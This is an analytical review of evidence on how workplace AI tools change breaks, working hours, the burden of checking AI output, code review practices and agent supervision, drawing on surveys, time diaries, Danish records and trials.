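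Researchers can't tell enrichment from overload without knowing what happened to people's old tasks. If a designer takes on some coding and gives up other work, the job has changed but may not have grown. They would also need to know whether the designer can hand the coding back to an engineer without penalty, and whether managers have already raised targets to include it.

A company could find out whether the added tasks enrich jobs or overload workers by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams first and recording tasks, hours and exhaustion in all its teams for a year. It would also need to record these for the specialists who help those teams, because an engineer may have to work longer to support a designer's more interesting job. If jobs were enriched, people would exchange old tasks for new ones and learn to do the new ones well, with no rise in exhaustion. Signs of overload would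 be task lists and requests for help that kept growing, and rising exhaustion even among people who still said they liked the tools.

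## How breaks disappear and whether the workday grows

Employees at the company in the Berkeley study did some of their extra work during breaks. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which "dissolved some of the natural stopping points in the workday", Ye told Counts. This doesn't establish whether the workday also got longer.

### How a prompt fills a pause

Many office tasks are slow to start. Someone with seven minutes before a meeting would not normally begin a report, because finding the documents and writing an opening takes longer than that. With an AI tool, they can describe the report in two sentences and have the tool draft it during the meeting. When they read the draft afterward, they usually find something to correct and write another prompt. In their magazine article, Ranganathan and Ye also describe employees who sent a last prompt before leaving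 their desks so that the tool could work while they were away.

Waiting for a computer to finish a task also used to give people a break. Some employees at the company ran several AI agents at once, so while one was working they could turn to another that had finished. Ye described a rhythm in which "both the human and the machine were constantly in motion".

Six two-minute prompts spread over lunch and the evening add up to only 12 minutes of work but can interrupt rest six times. Ye gave Counts no figures for how often people sent such prompts. Some of the prompts may have replaced older interruptions, since many office workers were already reading email over lunch and after dinner.

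### What breaks do for recovery

Short breaks have a modest benefit. Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022), in *"Give me a break!"*, pooled 22 samples, totalling 2,335 people, from studies of breaks of ten minutes or less. Breaks increased energy by d = 0.36 and reduced fatigue by d = 0.35, where d is the difference between the averages with and without a break, divided by the standard deviation. At d = 0.36, the average person who has had a break feels more energetic than about 64% of people who have not. The effect on performance was 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance, although longer breaks helped performance more.

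Recovery in the evening depends partly on what psychologists call detachment, which means not thinking about work as well as not doing it. Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work*, found that people who detach more report less exhaustion, less fatigue and better sleep. The associations were small to medium. Most of the pooled studies measured detachment and wellbeing at the same time, so part of the association may exist because exhausted people find it harder to detach.

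Sending a prompt after dinner takes a minute, but the sender may keep thinking about the task until the answer arrives, and then about the answer. Prompts could therefore harm recovery more than the minutes they take would suggest. This is an inference, because both meta-analyses draw on research from before generative AI was common at work. The Berkeley interviews offer some direct support, since Ranganathan and Ye report that some employees realised in hindsight that their breaks no longer restored them as much once prompting had become a habit.

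AI could also give people more rest if they spent the time it saves on breaks, but survey results differ on how many do. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers by Zoom and the polling firm Morning Consult. Among those who used AI, 76% said they saved at least half an hour a day. Royle writes that most were stepping away from their desks, for example to run errands or exercise, instead of taking on more tasks.

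In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark in late 2024. Fewer than 10% of those who used AI chatbots said they used the time they saved for extra breaks or leisure, while 85% said they moved it to other tasks and about 30% said they spent more time on the task that had become faster. The percentages add up to more than 100, so people could evidently give more than one answer.

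The Danish figures are more reliable, since Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample from official registers and checked that it resembled the wider population. Zoom also sells AI tools and benefits from the idea that they free people's afternoons. But the Danish survey is more than a year older, and people may have become more willing to take time off as the savings grew, and may also have become more willing to admit it.

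### Longer workday spans in ActivTrak's data

The most widely reported evidence of longer days is ActivTrak's comparison of the computer activity of 9,140 AI users and non-users between 1 April and 25 September. The company published it on 29 October 2026 under the heading *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*. Tech Times UK reports that non-users had an average workday span of 7.6 hours. The averages for groups of AI users ranged from 8.4 to 9.1 hours, and the 90 minutes in the heading is the difference between 7.6 and 9.1.

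A workday span is the time between a person's first and last recorded activity, including breaks, so a single prompt at 8:30 p.m. extends the span of a nine-to-five day to eleven and a half hours. Someone who goes to the gym for two hours in the afternoon and makes up the time after dinner also has a longer span without working more. Spans can grow because people use AI in the evening, as at the Berkeley company, or because they take time off in the middle of the day, as in Zoom's survey.

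ActivTrak also measured work outside scheduled hours. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, did 18 minutes more of this work than non-users. But it made up almost the same share of the workday, 32.3% for heavy users and 31.9% for non-users. Heavy users would probably have had a clearly larger share if AI mainly pushed work into the evening.

A selection effect probably explains much of the gap in workday span between AI users and non-users. Every group of AI users in ActivTrak's data had an average span at least 48 minutes longer than that of non-users. This includes light users, who spent less than ten minutes a day in AI tools, and such brief use is unlikely to lengthen a day by that much. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the ActivTrak research group, nevertheless said the research showed that AI "contributes to longer workdays".

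ActivTrak sells employers software that monitors how their staff work. Its website advertises the product as a way to measure AI's impact and find out where AI belongs. Employers have more reason to buy it if they believe AI has effects they cannot see, which is a reason to check the company's findings against other data. But we can't tell from this incentive in which direction the findings might be wrong, because ActivTrak has published results that point both ways.

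In mid-2026, *AI Adoption Maturity 1H 2026* (Altemus, 2026) reported on a larger ActivTrak analysis of 120,620 workers at 1,009 organisations. The 2,369 people who used AI most intensively had an average workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for those who used it for everyday tasks. Altemus concluded that intensive use goes with shorter days and that the data suggested "the exact opposite" of a treadmill of overwork. This comparison has the same weakness as the October one, since the most intensive users may have had different jobs. The figures are also hard to reconcile with October's, because both of these groups had shorter spans than the non-users did then, although both analyses use the term "workday span". ActivTrak may have changed its definition or included different kinds of worker.

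ActivTrak's 2026 annual report used a better comparison for part of its data, comparing 10,584 AI users with their own records from before they started using AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI did not save these users time in any category of activity. According to ActivTrak, time spent rose by 27% to 346% depending on the category, with email up 104%, and the company concluded that AI does not reduce workloads.

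These increases cannot apply to the whole working day. If everything people did took at least 27% longer, an eight-hour day would grow to more than ten hours. In the same report, the average workday across all employees fell from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, although 80% of employees used AI. Either the categories leave out much of the day, or the 10,584 people must have been very unusual. Productive time, as ActivTrak defines it, rose by 19 minutes even as the workday shortened, which suggests that people fitted more work into the day rather than working longer hours.

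Weekends are an exception to the shrinking workday. ActivTrak found that over three years, productive time rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes on Saturdays, and from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes on Sundays. These averages presumably include only people who worked on those days. The company did not separate AI users from others, so the figures do not show whether AI contributed to the change.

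### Time diaries in the United States

Diaries can capture work that people do at home, including unpaid work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which an interviewer asks each person what they did over the previous 24 hours and records it in 15-minute intervals. The researchers estimated each person's weekly working time by multiplying that day's total by seven. They excluded the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than those who build it.

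Their main test compares 2022 with 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers 8,148 people. The survey does not ask whether they used AI, so Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with, and tested whether working time rose more in the higher-ranked ones. For each step of one percentile in the ranking, weekly work rose by 0.075 hours. An occupation at the 75th percentile is 50 steps above one at the 25th, which gives

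0.075 × 50 = 3.75 extra hours of work a week.

Leisure fell by a similar amount, 3.85 hours. The estimated change in work hours has a t-statistic of 2.57, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.6 hours. This is evidence of an increase, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers found the increase only in occupations where people had typically worked less than 45 hours a week.

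An increase of 3.75 hours a week seems too large for ChatGPT's first year, because it is an average over everyone in an occupation, including people who did not use AI. A survey by other economists found that only 24% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. If AI affected only the people who used it, each of them would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to produce that average, even if AI use was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, which is a generous assumption for 2023. That seems too many, so either AI also lengthened the days of non-users or something else changed in those occupations that year. The comparison also includes only one year before ChatGPT, so hours in the exposed occupations may already have been rising relative to others.

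Jiang and colleagues also looked at older kinds of AI, using 124,385 diaries from 2004 to 2023. To measure exposure, they had an OpenAI model compare job descriptions with influential AI patents, which ranged from automatic text completion to lane detection for cars. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. When they compared each occupation only with itself over time, to exclude permanent differences between occupations, the figure fell to 1.15 hours. This smaller estimate is more believable, but it is mostly about software that has little in common with a chatbot.

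In the long series of diaries, people in more exposed occupations also gave up time for relaxing, socialising and travel, while their time with television, games and other screens hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues cite research linking leisure away from screens to better psychological recovery. If that link is causal, people lost the leisure that would have helped them recover most.

### Danish records

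Humlum and Vestergaard could observe both who used AI and how many hours they worked because they linked workers' survey answers to monthly records from the Danish tax authorities, which cover earnings and hours for every job in the country. The study circulated from May 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), and the March 2026 revision uses records up to December 2024. It covers occupations where chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and office clerks.

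Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no change in recorded hours, and their confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. That is about 45 minutes in Denmark's standard 37-hour week, so even the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' interval is slightly outside the Danish range. Earnings should rise if people work more paid hours, but Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on the earnings of daily users or of people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

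Their data also show that a simple comparison of users and non-users can mislead. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar workers who did not use chatbots, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. A researcher with records from 2024 alone might have credited AI with the difference. The longer workdays among ActivTrak's AI users could also predate their use of AI.

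The Danish study's main weakness on this question is that its records probably miss unpaid work. A salaried employee who sends prompts every evening is unlikely to report the time, and the employer has no reason to record it. The study is therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not change paid hours, but much weaker evidence about work during lunch breaks and evenings.

### A randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot

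A randomised trial removes the selection effect, because chance decides who gets the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave a random half of the workers a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise emails, draft text and answer questions about meetings. Microsoft's software recorded both groups' activity for six months. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they could not choose who received a licence.

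Before the trial, the workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. A licence reduced this by 1.29 hours (standard error 0.19), so the true effect probably lies between 0.9 and 1.7 hours. People answered about as many email conversations as before. Time in video meetings rose by five minutes a week, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and the number of documents people completed did not clearly change. Dillon and colleagues think email changed because people can reorganise their own inbox, whereas shorter meetings require colleagues to agree.

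Many of the workers rarely used their licence, and the average one used Copilot in only 41% of weeks. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had been given a licence. For them, the reduction was 3.56 hours, or 31%. To get this estimate, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in regular use that the licences produced, about 36 percentage points. This method assumes that the licences had no effect on people who used Copilot less often. If occasional users also saved time, 3.56 hours is too high.

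Time spent on email outside working hours fell by 18 minutes a week, from about 2 hours 11 minutes, and by 50 minutes for regular users. This is the best evidence that an AI tool can reduce evening work, but it is incomplete because the researchers measured time in particular programs, not total working time. Someone who spent those 18 minutes asking another chatbot for work ideas would still appear to have worked less in the evening.

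### Why the results differ

The studies cover different people and different tools, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Study | Comparison | AI tools of the period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | AI users and non-users at client companies | Browser chatbots and AI built into work software, 2026 | Spans 0.8 to 1.5 hours a day longer |
| Jiang and colleagues | More and less exposed US occupations | ChatGPT in its first year | 3.75 more hours of work a week |
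| Humlum and Vestergaard | Users and non-users in the same Danish occupation | Chatbots up to December 2024 | No change in recorded hours |
| Dillon and colleagues | Workers with and without a random licence | Early Copilot, 2023–24 | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week, meetings unchanged |

The American and Danish results could both be right if AI lengthened the workday for everyone in an exposed occupation. For example, clients might expect more once competitors work faster, so people who never use a chatbot would also have to work more. Jiang and colleagues would detect this because they compare whole occupations. A comparison of Danish users with non-users in the same occupation would not show it, because both groups would work more.

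Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such an effect and found little sign of it. Their 11 occupations accounted for a stable 20% of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after chatbots arrived. If everyone in them had started working 10% more, roughly the increase that Jiang and colleagues estimate, the share would have risen to about 21.6%, provided the number of jobs stayed the same. This check relies on recorded hours, so it has the same gap as the rest of the Danish study.

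Differences between countries may also matter. Jiang and colleagues found longer days mainly where workers had little bargaining power, for instance because a few employers dominated local hiring. Collective agreements cover some of the Danish occupations, including teaching, and may have limited any increase there. But Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings in occupations with more flexible pay, such as software development and marketing.

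The dates are a more serious limitation, because none of the three academic studies covers a period after December 2024 and Ye's fieldwork began in April 2025. The Copilot of 2023 could summarise a long email conversation, but it could not work on a task for an hour while its user had lunch. Starting a job before leaving the desk and checking on it later is mostly a habit of people who use AI agents. The only evidence on the tools of 2026 comes from comparisons such as ActivTrak's, which cannot separate the effect of AI from the habits of the people who use it.

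Even with newer data, working hours would be a poor measure of lost breaks. A Danish office worker might be paid for 37 hours, save four of them with a chatbot, fill those with other tasks and send a few prompts during lunch. Official records would show no change, although the work had become more intense. A time diary with 15-minute intervals would probably also miss the lunchtime prompts.

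## The work of supervising and checking AI

Checking work is the time people spend giving AI systems context and reviewing, correcting and connecting their output. A prompt takes a minute to write, but someone then has to read the answer and often correct it. This work uses up some of the time AI saves, and it can become a large part of the job for someone who runs several AI agents at once.

### A morning with four agents

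Suppose a software engineer starts the day by asking one agent to fix a login fault, a second to write tests, a third to move customer records and a fourth to update a user guide. For each task, the engineer has to write down what the agent should produce, which files it must leave alone and how to tell when the work is finished. The engineer also has to give the agents information that colleagues know but haven't written down, such as which of two customer databases is out of date.

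The first agent stops to ask permission to change a shared file while the engineer is still writing instructions for the fourth. By the time the engineer has looked at the file and answered, the second agent has finished and the third has failed. The engineer reads the new tests, sends two of them back, works out why the records didn't move and returns to the login repair. Before lunch, the engineer finds that two agents have changed the same code in incompatible ways and has to reconcile the changes by hand.

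None of these steps takes long, but the engineer has to remember the state of four half-finished tasks all morning. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, quote a programmer who had six working copies of a project open and four features half-written, and who felt they were "losing the plot entirely".

Agents are also poor at signalling which request matters most. An engineer at Anthropic compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, links this remark to older research on automation, which held that a good automated teammate must keep track of what the people around it are doing and trying to achieve. Without that information, an agent cannot judge when an interruption is worthwhile, so the engineer has to open every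 request to see whether it is urgent.

### What switching attention costs

People who return to a task have to recall its goal, what they have already tried and what they meant to do next. Part of their attention may also stay with the task they have just left, especially if it is unfinished.

In a 2008 experiment, *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of office emails, with and without interruptions by phone and instant message. People finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes when they were interrupted, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and in just under 23 minutes when they were not. The quality of the emails did not differ, but people reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort when they were interrupted. They had apparently made up for the interruptions by working faster.

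This is work intensification on a small scale, and a manager who looked only at speed and quality would have mistaken it for an improvement. Each task in the experiment took less than half an hour, so the results don't show whether people can keep up the faster pace all day. Reviewing unfamiliar code is also harder to resume than answering emails, so the engineer with four agents may lose time as well as energy. However, it's easier for the engineer to let an agent wait than to ignore a ringing phone.

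### Hours saved and hours spent checking

The software company Glean has tried to measure how much time checking work takes. Its Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, half of them were in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia, and they answered in December and January. In Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, workers estimate that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. They also spend an average of 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", which includes 2.3 hours supplying context, 2.2 hours supervising output and 1.7 hours debugging mistakes. The net gain would therefore be

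11 − 6.4 = 4.6 hours a week.

This holds only if workers didn't account for checking time when they estimated their savings. Glean implies that they didn't, because it says more than half of the 11 hours comes back in another form, but it doesn't give the wording of the question. If workers had already allowed for checking, subtracting it again counts it twice, and the net gain is the full 11 hours.

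The gain could also be smaller than 4.6 hours. Glean reports that botsitting takes up 37% of the time people spend on AI, producing work 36%, and learning tools and building agents the remaining 27%. If 6.4 hours is 37% of the total, people spend about 17.3 hours a week on AI, including about 4.7 on learning and building. Subtracting those 4.7 hours as well leaves a net gain of about zero. As a long-run estimate, zero would be too pessimistic, because an agent built this month may save time for a year.

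All of these figures rest on people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating how much time they save. Eleven hours is also far more than the 1.3 hours a week that people saved on email with a licence in the randomised trial of Microsoft Copilot, although that trial tested a much earlier tool and measured only part of the working week.

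Glean's study is a survey by a company that sells AI software for searching an employer's own documents and messages. In the headline of its press release, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean also blames a lack of context for using up the gains. Better access to company documents would address part of the 2.3 hours, but Glean concedes that an AI tool can retrieve several sales forecasts with no way to identify the final one. It also acknowledges that some checking is part of using AI responsibly.

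HR Dive reports that frequent botsitters, who spend at least 40% of their AI time on this work, were 73% more likely than others to be looking for a new job. This is a correlation, so botsitting may not be why they want to leave. In a disorganised company, where nobody knows which document is current, people would have to supply more context to AI and would also have more reasons to resign. Fear of job loss could also play a part. In the same survey, 51% of heavy AI users worried that AI could eliminate their role, compared with 33% of light users.

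Debugging seems to be the most tiring part of the work. People were 40% more likely to say that AI wore them out for every additional 10% of their AI time they spent debugging. Debugging also seems common, since Glean reports that 36% of AI sessions need substantial rework or a complete restart. When the first answer is poor, 60% of users try the same prompt in another tool, which gives them a second answer to check and compare with the first.

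### "AI brain fry"

A 2026 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study examined the mental strain of this work through a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies, according to BCG's notice of the study. The researchers, led by Julie Bedard, use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it at some point. Some described a buzzing feeling or a mental fog.

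The 14% figure is hard to interpret because the question included the word "ever", so one exhausting afternoon is enough for a yes. Respondents also had to judge whether AI caused their fatigue. Someone who had slept badly and spent the day with a chatbot might answer either way. The survey therefore gives a rough idea of how many people recognise the experience, but not of how many have it in a typical week.

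Fortune (2026) reported that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, spent 14% more mental effort at work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores, but Bedard and colleagues found no such difference in mental fatigue.

BCG suggests that handing repetitive tasks to AI spares people emotional exhaustion because it leaves time for more creative and enjoyable work. Supervising an agent is a new demand, and the same person can delegate some tasks and supervise others in a day. An accountant might let AI sort receipts, which needs only a glance, and then spend an hour looking for errors in an AI-written tax memo. A survey question about total AI use would combine the two, which may be one reason studies of AI and wellbeing disagree.

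The survey does not establish that oversight causes fatigue. People who oversee AI intensively may already have more demanding jobs, and Bedard told Axios that the team had noticed the problem among people seen as very high performers. UNLEASH (2026), a publication for human resources managers, also mentions too much switching between tasks and tools, which is common in busy jobs with or without AI.

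Fortune reports that 34% of respondents with brain fry intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of other respondents. The group with brain fry was small, at most about 208 of the 1,488 respondents. People who already disliked their jobs may also have been more likely to say that AI exhausted them, a caveat that applies to Glean's figure on job-seeking as well.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

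Many people who check AI output, like the engineers in the Berkeley study, did not ask for that output. In software companies, a colleague usually reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the product, so if AI helps every author write more, reviewers have more to check.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed this process at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, an example of how targets can rise after new tools are introduced. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

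The company reached its goal in the tenth month. AI probably accounts for much, but not necessarily all, of the increase. Using difference-in-differences, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised the output of the developers who used it about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
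|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company also had more developers, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026. The percentages in the table imply that the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, silent approvals rose from 50 to about 155, and pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

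The commented reviews were spread across 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per person barely increased. This matches He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the reviewers' additional load was approvals without comment. The records don't show how long an approval took, so some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But it looks as if the company coped with the extra code mainly by checking a smaller share of it closely and leaving more of the checking to software. That would have limited the extra work for reviewers, but it would also have left people at the company knowing less about the product.

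So far this does not seem to have caused a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but total output rose faster. The researchers also warn that these measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take longer than a few months to appear.

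AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same author in the same month. They attracted about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of correction. He and colleagues think this reflects a backlog for reviewers rather than worse code. Developers were also active on slightly more days, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output.

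Code review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were common. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes received 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as changes did in early 2024, and other changes received 46% as many.

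The fall in comments partly reflects the paper's use of a rate per thousand lines, which drops if changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each. Some of the changes without detectable AI use may have involved AI. The share of changes that got a human review fell most steeply among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", to less than 30%. Their share was already only about 50% in early 2024, so part of the gap between them and other developers existed before they had agents.

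### Human attention at Anthropic

Anthropic uses agents more heavily than almost any other employer, and in October 2026 it published data on how its staff supervise them. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents under employees' direct control were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention is now the main limit on what the agents can produce.

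*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, explains how the researchers calculated the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours. They added up the time of all agent sessions, including parallel ones, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employee hours, they multiplied the number of staff by 40 hours a week. The true ratio is lower if employees work more than that, and some of the agents' hours may be shorter waits.

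About 80% of the time in these sessions passed while an agent waited for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the figure this way in the body of the *Fortune* article on the report, as does 박정환. The article's summary line instead attributes 80% of session "delays" to agents waiting for people. Under the first description, an agent might typically work for two minutes and then wait eight for an answer, for example, while the second could be true even if agents hardly waited at all, as long as people caused most of the delays.

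An agent can sit idle without its user being too busy to attend to it. For example, an employee who leaves a session open during an hour-long meeting adds an hour to its elapsed time without working on it. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It may matter to the employees, though. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the sense of "potential work" from having so many AI helpers "gnaws at me", according to Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding*. People who feel this way may start another agent instead of leaving the first one idle.

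Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees, reading at 250 words a minute, would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading could get through less than a tenth of the output.

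Engineers don't have to read everything an agent writes, since much of it is intermediate work or code that a test can check. But they have to decide which small part to read, and they are still responsible for the rest.

Some employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. They write instructions that agents can reuse, have one agent review another's work, or set up dashboards to monitor many agents at once. One employee made an agent that sorts other agents' requests by importance. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and found that its share of employees' sessions rose from 10% to 22%. According to 박정환, they used an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The percentages are therefore shares of conversations with Claude, not of working time. They also leave out ordinary checking, such as an engineer correcting an agent's code.

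Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, 20% of the answers to an open question about how AI had changed daily work described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes". Employees chose what to write about, so others may have experienced the same shift without mentioning it.

The 20% rise in the median employee's meeting time over the past year is weaker evidence that supervising AI adds to workloads. Anthropic tripled in size over the same period and hired heavily in sales, finance and recruiting, and a larger company needs more coordination. Meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who do not manage anyone, so the change in the mix of jobs does not explain the whole increase, but the company's growth still could. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which they have to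 discuss with each other. Anthropic found in a 2025 study of its staff that some people collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. Meetings could have increased even so if people ask Claude their quick questions and meet colleagues to settle larger ones.

### Will better agents need less checking?

Suppose an agent can work for *w* minutes before it needs a person, and then takes up *a* minutes of that person's attention. One person can keep at most

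(*w* + *a*) / *a*

agents busy. If *w* is 10 minutes and *a* is 5, that makes three agents, which fill the whole hour with checking. If a better model can work for 55 minutes before it needs the same five minutes of attention, the limit rises to 12 agents. Someone who still runs three agents will spend only 15 minutes an hour on them, but someone who runs 12 will be as busy as before and have four times as many tasks to keep in mind.

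The calculation assumes that each check still takes five minutes, but an agent will usually produce more to read in 55 minutes than in ten. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking three agents will again take up 48 minutes of every hour. Greater reliability therefore reduces checking only if people do not respond by running more agents or assigning much larger tasks.

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Anthropic's employees turn to harder problems as soon as a new model is available. AI agents' hours there overtook those of employees only in March, and five months later they were six times as high. Anthropic's research also finds that customers give its coding agent more complex and more valuable tasks as models improve. At the company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

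These are software companies with ambitious targets and an almost unlimited list of things to build. A payroll office that pays the same 400 people every month has about the same amount of work each time, so it doesn't need a dozen AI agents. If its software makes fewer mistakes, the staff will have less to correct and may get some time back, unless the employer gives them other work.

Greater reliability can also make people check a tool's work less carefully, and Glean believes its survey shows signs of this. The survey asked about careless habits such as passing on AI-generated work without adequate review, and 92% of Claude users admitted to at least one, compared with 34% of Microsoft Copilot users. More Claude users also reported productivity gains, 59% against 51%. But ChatGPT users were the most likely to report gains, at 67%, and only 71% of them admitted to careless habits. The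 survey compared just four tools, each used by different kinds of people, so it is weak evidence that better tools cause carelessness.

Wilmers and colleagues compared code that AI agents wrote with code that the same employees wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. According to 박정환, the two kinds were equally likely to be deleted or reversed later. This is a good argument for giving routine AI-written code no more scrutiny than human code, but a weaker one for giving it less, because employees may have corrected the agents' mistakes before the code entered the records.

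Skipping a check may also just postpone the work. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain if asked. When such work fails, someone has to read it for the first time, probably in a hurry and without the instructions the agent was given.

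## Why saved time turns into more output

Checking AI's output uses up part of the time it saves, but people often have some left over. Whether they go home earlier depends on how many more tasks they take on.

### How many extra tasks cancel the saving

A person's working time is the product of two quantities:

hours worked = number of tasks × time per task,

where the time per task includes checking. Suppose an accountant completes 40 one-hour tasks a week. AI cuts the work on each task to 36 minutes but adds 12 minutes of checking, so a task now takes 48 minutes, 20% less than before. The same 40 tasks take 32 hours, which is a four-day week. If the accountant completes 50 tasks instead, 25% more, the week is back to 40 hours, and with 55 tasks it grows to 44.

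In general, if AI reduces the time per task by a share *s*, hours fall only if the number of tasks grows by less than

*s* / (1 − *s*).

If the accountant did no checking, *s* would be 0.4 in this example, and they could take on up to 67% more tasks without working a longer week. Twelve minutes of checking per task lowers that limit to 25%.

The more time AI saves, the more work is needed to fill it. Jacobs quotes Anine Aarvold Harto, a Norwegian systems developer, who spoke of having to produce more if a two-day task now takes two hours. In this hypothetical example, assuming eight-hour days, the task shrinks from 16 hours to two, so a developer would have to complete eight such tasks to fill the original time. The proportional saving over a whole week would be smaller, because developers also spend time on meetings, planning and other work that AI may speed up much less.

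When tasks take less time, the number of tasks rises more in some jobs than in others. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, ε. If each 1% cut in the time per task leads to about ε% more tasks, hours worked are proportional to (time per task)^(1 − ε). The table applies this to the accountant, whose tasks now take 20% less time.

| Elasticity ε | Tasks a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
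| 0 | 40 | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 56 | 44.7 |

A payroll office with a fixed number of people to pay has an elasticity close to zero, while a software company's may be above 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued similarly in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that Britain burned more coal.

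Even if hours stay the same, the work that remains may be harder. According to MIT Sloan, David Autor and Neil Thompson found that spellcheck and autocorrect made proofreaders' advanced skills more valuable by automating the easier corrections. A proofreader who no longer corrects simple misspellings spends more of each hour on difficult judgments.

### The cycle of rising expectations

Ye explained the growth in tasks to Counts as a cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, more output raises expectations, and higher expectations pressure people to expand their work further. Suppose an analyst who used to write one market report a week starts writing two with AI. In the first month, the second report is a welcome extra. By the next quarter, colleagues' plans depend on it, and going back to one report would look like a decline. Ye said that because people often take the first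 step voluntarily and even find it exciting, expectations can reset gradually until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance".

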